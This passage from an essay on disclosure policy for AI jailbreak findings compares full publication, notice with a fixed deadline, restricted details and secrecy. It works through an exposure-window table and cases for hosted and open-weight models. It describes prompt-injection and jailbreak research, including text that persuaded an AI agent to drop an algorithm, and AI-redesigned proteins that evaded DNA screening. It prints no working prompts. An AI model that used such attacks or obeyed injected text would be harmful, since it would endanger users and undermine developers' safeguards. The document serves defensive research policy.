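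But such a summary needn't have contained a working attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard puts pressure on named companies by publishing how cheaply its software broke their models, and readers can see which companies are behind without seeing the prompts. Moussouris's review is another partial answer, since she read the report in private and then explained in public what she thought it showed. Her review would have been more convincing if someone other than Anthropic had chosen the reviewer, because the company wanted its models back on sale.

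Withholding an exact prompt therefore often does only modest harm. Hiding the whole finding does much more, so an argument for withholding the prompt doesn't necessarily justify hiding the finding.

### When to publish, how much and to whom

Shevlane and Dafoe note that the effects of disclosure depend on what knowledge researchers share, with whom and when. These choices are separate, though people often discuss disclosure as a single choice between openness and secrecy. For example, a finder could send a full report to the developer today, publish the success rates next week, and let approved researchers see the prompts next month.

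Different parts of a publication also help different attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to be most useful to people with little skill, because a skilled reader could write it from the paper. An original idea is most useful to skilled people who hadn't quite thought of it themselves. Coding agents make low-skilled attackers less dependent on published code, so withholding code protects less than it did in 2020.

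In the exposure-window model, publishing later changes when attackers see the description, while omitting detail changes how long they then need to build the attack. Suppose somebody reports a jailbreak on day 0, the developer of a hosted model needs 18 days to block it, and nobody else finds it until day 60. The jailbreak also works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

| What the finder does | Attackers can use it from | Exposure of the hosted model | Exposure of downloaded copies |
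|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything on day 0 | Day 0 | 18 days | Day 0 onwards |
| Omits the code on day 0; attackers need 14 days | Day 14 | 4 days | Day 14 onwards |
| Omits the code on day 0; an agent needs 28 minutes | Day 0 | Just under 18 days | Day 0 onwards |
| Publishes everything on day 18 | Day 18 | None | Day 18 onwards |
| Never publishes | Day 60 | None | Day 60 onwards |

When attackers needed two weeks to write the attack code, leaving it out of the publication removed 14 of the 18 days of exposure. Once an agent can write the code in 28 minutes, leaving it out removes only 28 minutes. Delaying publication until day 18 removes all the exposure for the hosted model, however fast attackers are.

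Downloaded copies stay vulnerable however long publication is delayed. Delay only postpones the attacks, and by day 60 someone else has found the jailbreak anyway. The delay is useful if other people can prepare during those weeks, for instance by protecting whatever the attacker would target. Otherwise, the same harm just happens later.

Limiting the audience delays everyone else's access until someone leaks the material. If 50 approved researchers each independently had a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. A smaller group is therefore safer, but it is less likely to include someone who would spot a mistake.

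### Four publication policies

Researchers combine these choices in many ways, but most proposals resemble one of four policies.

| Policy | When | How much | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | As soon as the work is ready | Everything, including code | Everyone |
| Notice and a fixed deadline | After a fix or an agreed date | Usually everything | Developers first, then everyone |
| Public findings, restricted details | Often after a fix | Results in public; prompts and code kept back | Details only for approved researchers |
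| No publication | Never, or not until the danger has passed | At most, that the finding exists | Developers and perhaps governments |

The case for full publication is strongest when an attack is easy to rebuild. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) released the text used to persuade an AI agent to remove one algorithm from a list. It argued that anyone could write a similar text, so withholding this one would hardly slow attackers but would stop other people from checking the paper's main claim. It also released a tool for detecting the problem, which it described as the more useful part. JailbreakBench similarly argues that shared collections of attacks make it easier to compare attacks and defences, which should help researchers find better defences sooner.

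Some of these supporters warn companies before publishing. The JailbreakBench team first sent its material to leading AI companies, and the *Nothing Breaks* researchers had begun to notify the makers of one affected product. Some other arguments for openness come from software. A column in SC Media argues that faster attacks haven't changed the basic case for publishing proof-of-concept code. That case depends heavily on defenders having a patch to install, and many jailbreaks have no equivalent fix.

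Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a policy of **notice and a fixed deadline**, run by an independent body. Its main advantage is that secrecy ends whether or not the developer cooperates. The *GitInject* researchers took this approach. They sent GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full instructions for reproducing the attacks, along with suggested countermeasures, and released the attack scenarios only after the agreed period ended.

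*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives some theoretical support to a limited head start. It uses game theory to study how an AI company should release a model that can find software flaws. The best strategy it finds is to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate release. Never releasing the model to the public does worse than the head start. Some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials with varied assumptions. The 168-day figure shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks, because it concerns defenders who use a new model to repair many programs. Mozilla, for example, used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 Firefox flaws. For jailbreaks too, though, a head start helps only while defenders are using it.

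The most developed example of publishing findings while restricting the details comes from biology. In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with the suppliers and others to improve the screening. The team published only after the improvements were in wide use.

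*Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that their first submission to the journal *Science* failed because the description was too vague to reproduce the work from. The team solved this by publishing the paper and dividing the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. Researchers apply to a non-profit, IBBIS, and state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The team also made plans for releasing material once the risk subsides, and endowed IBBIS so that the system wouldn't depend on short-term funding.

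*BioDisclose* (2026) tests how much dangerous biological detail AI models reveal. It takes a similar approach, publishing its scoring rules, analysis code, overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 scenarios while restricting access to the dangerous details. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons made much the same choice.

This policy keeps most of the benefits of replication, but only for people the gatekeeper trusts. Students and hobbyists may find it hard to qualify, even though many jailbreaks come from hobbyists. The policy also takes money and staff. Having researchers ask the author directly, as with *ADVERSA*, is cheaper but leaves one person to decide who is genuine.

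Few people who study jailbreaks openly advocate **no publication**, although the confidentiality terms of the weapons-related bounties can have the same effect. The best case for it comes from fields where defence is nearly impossible. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether scientists should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge design would have helped a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter. A prompt that reliably gets instructions for a biological weapon may be similar, because once the developer has it, few others could use it to protect anyone.

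Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, saw an early version of the work by Horvitz's team and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this". The team eventually published in restricted form because the DNA suppliers had a fix. The *GitInject* researchers went further with one possible attack by declining to create the material it needed, so there was nothing to leak. They described the attack only as a proposal and left it out of their results.

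Permanent secrecy is hard for outsiders to check, though. If a developer alone decides which findings are too dangerous to mention, it can also hide the embarrassing ones. An outside body would at least need to know that each finding exists and whether the developer has dealt with it.

### A hosted model that the developer can fix in days

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for a leading hosted model. It works on requests for help with cyberattacks, no public jailbreak works as well, and the developer could block it within five days.

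Immediate full publication is a poor choice here because it exposes the model for five days, while waiting a week harms other researchers very little. Publishing immediately without the code would be only slightly better, unless the researcher also cut the description as heavily as the *Boundary Point* team did.

The natural policy is to give the company notice and a deadline. After the fix, the researcher can publish the method and even the code, provided that close variants no longer work and other companies' models aren't vulnerable. If other models are vulnerable, it is better to restrict access until those companies have fixes too. A permanent ban is hard to justify once the jailbreak has stopped working everywhere, so the confidentiality terms that continue after a fix seem too broad for a case like this.

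This argument depends on the developer using the time before the deadline to fix the jailbreak. If the developer ignores the report and the jailbreak still works at the deadline, normal software practice is for the finder to publish everything. That is reasonable for a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot rude, but if it provides serious help with attacks, full publication would endanger possible victims because of the developer's neglect. The finder could instead publish the success rate, the kinds of request affected and the date of the report, and send the full details to governments and other developers. That puts pressure on the developer without giving attackers the prompt. But it also makes the deadline a weaker threat than it is for software, because a developer may guess that nobody will publish the most dangerous details.

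### An open-weight model that nobody can recall

If the jailbreak works only on an open-weight model that many people have downloaded, nobody can repair their copies, so waiting 90 days for a fix has no purpose.

This case depends on whether attackers already have an equally good method, and they usually do. Simple techniques defeated GLM 5.3's safeguards in most tests, and Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. One more method adds little to what attackers can do with such a model, while publication gives researchers something to study and warns governments and companies not to rely on its safeguards. Publishing in full is then sensible, and restricting the details would mostly inconvenience honest readers. Before publishing, the finder should check whether the attack also works on hosted models, because their developers would need notice if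 it does.

The answer changes if the open-weight model has unusually strong safeguards and the jailbreak releases a dangerous ability that people can't easily get elsewhere. The finding would then give attackers something new, and no fix will reach the existing copies. Full publication and a fixed deadline are both unsuitable, since each would eventually put the attack in everyone's hands. Restricted access is suitable if outside experts can use the details to build defences. Otherwise, the finding should stay secret, though the finder should still tell the people who could protect the likely targets. Horvitz's team couldn't withdraw the protein-design tools, for example, but it could help DNA suppliers recognise what the tools produced.
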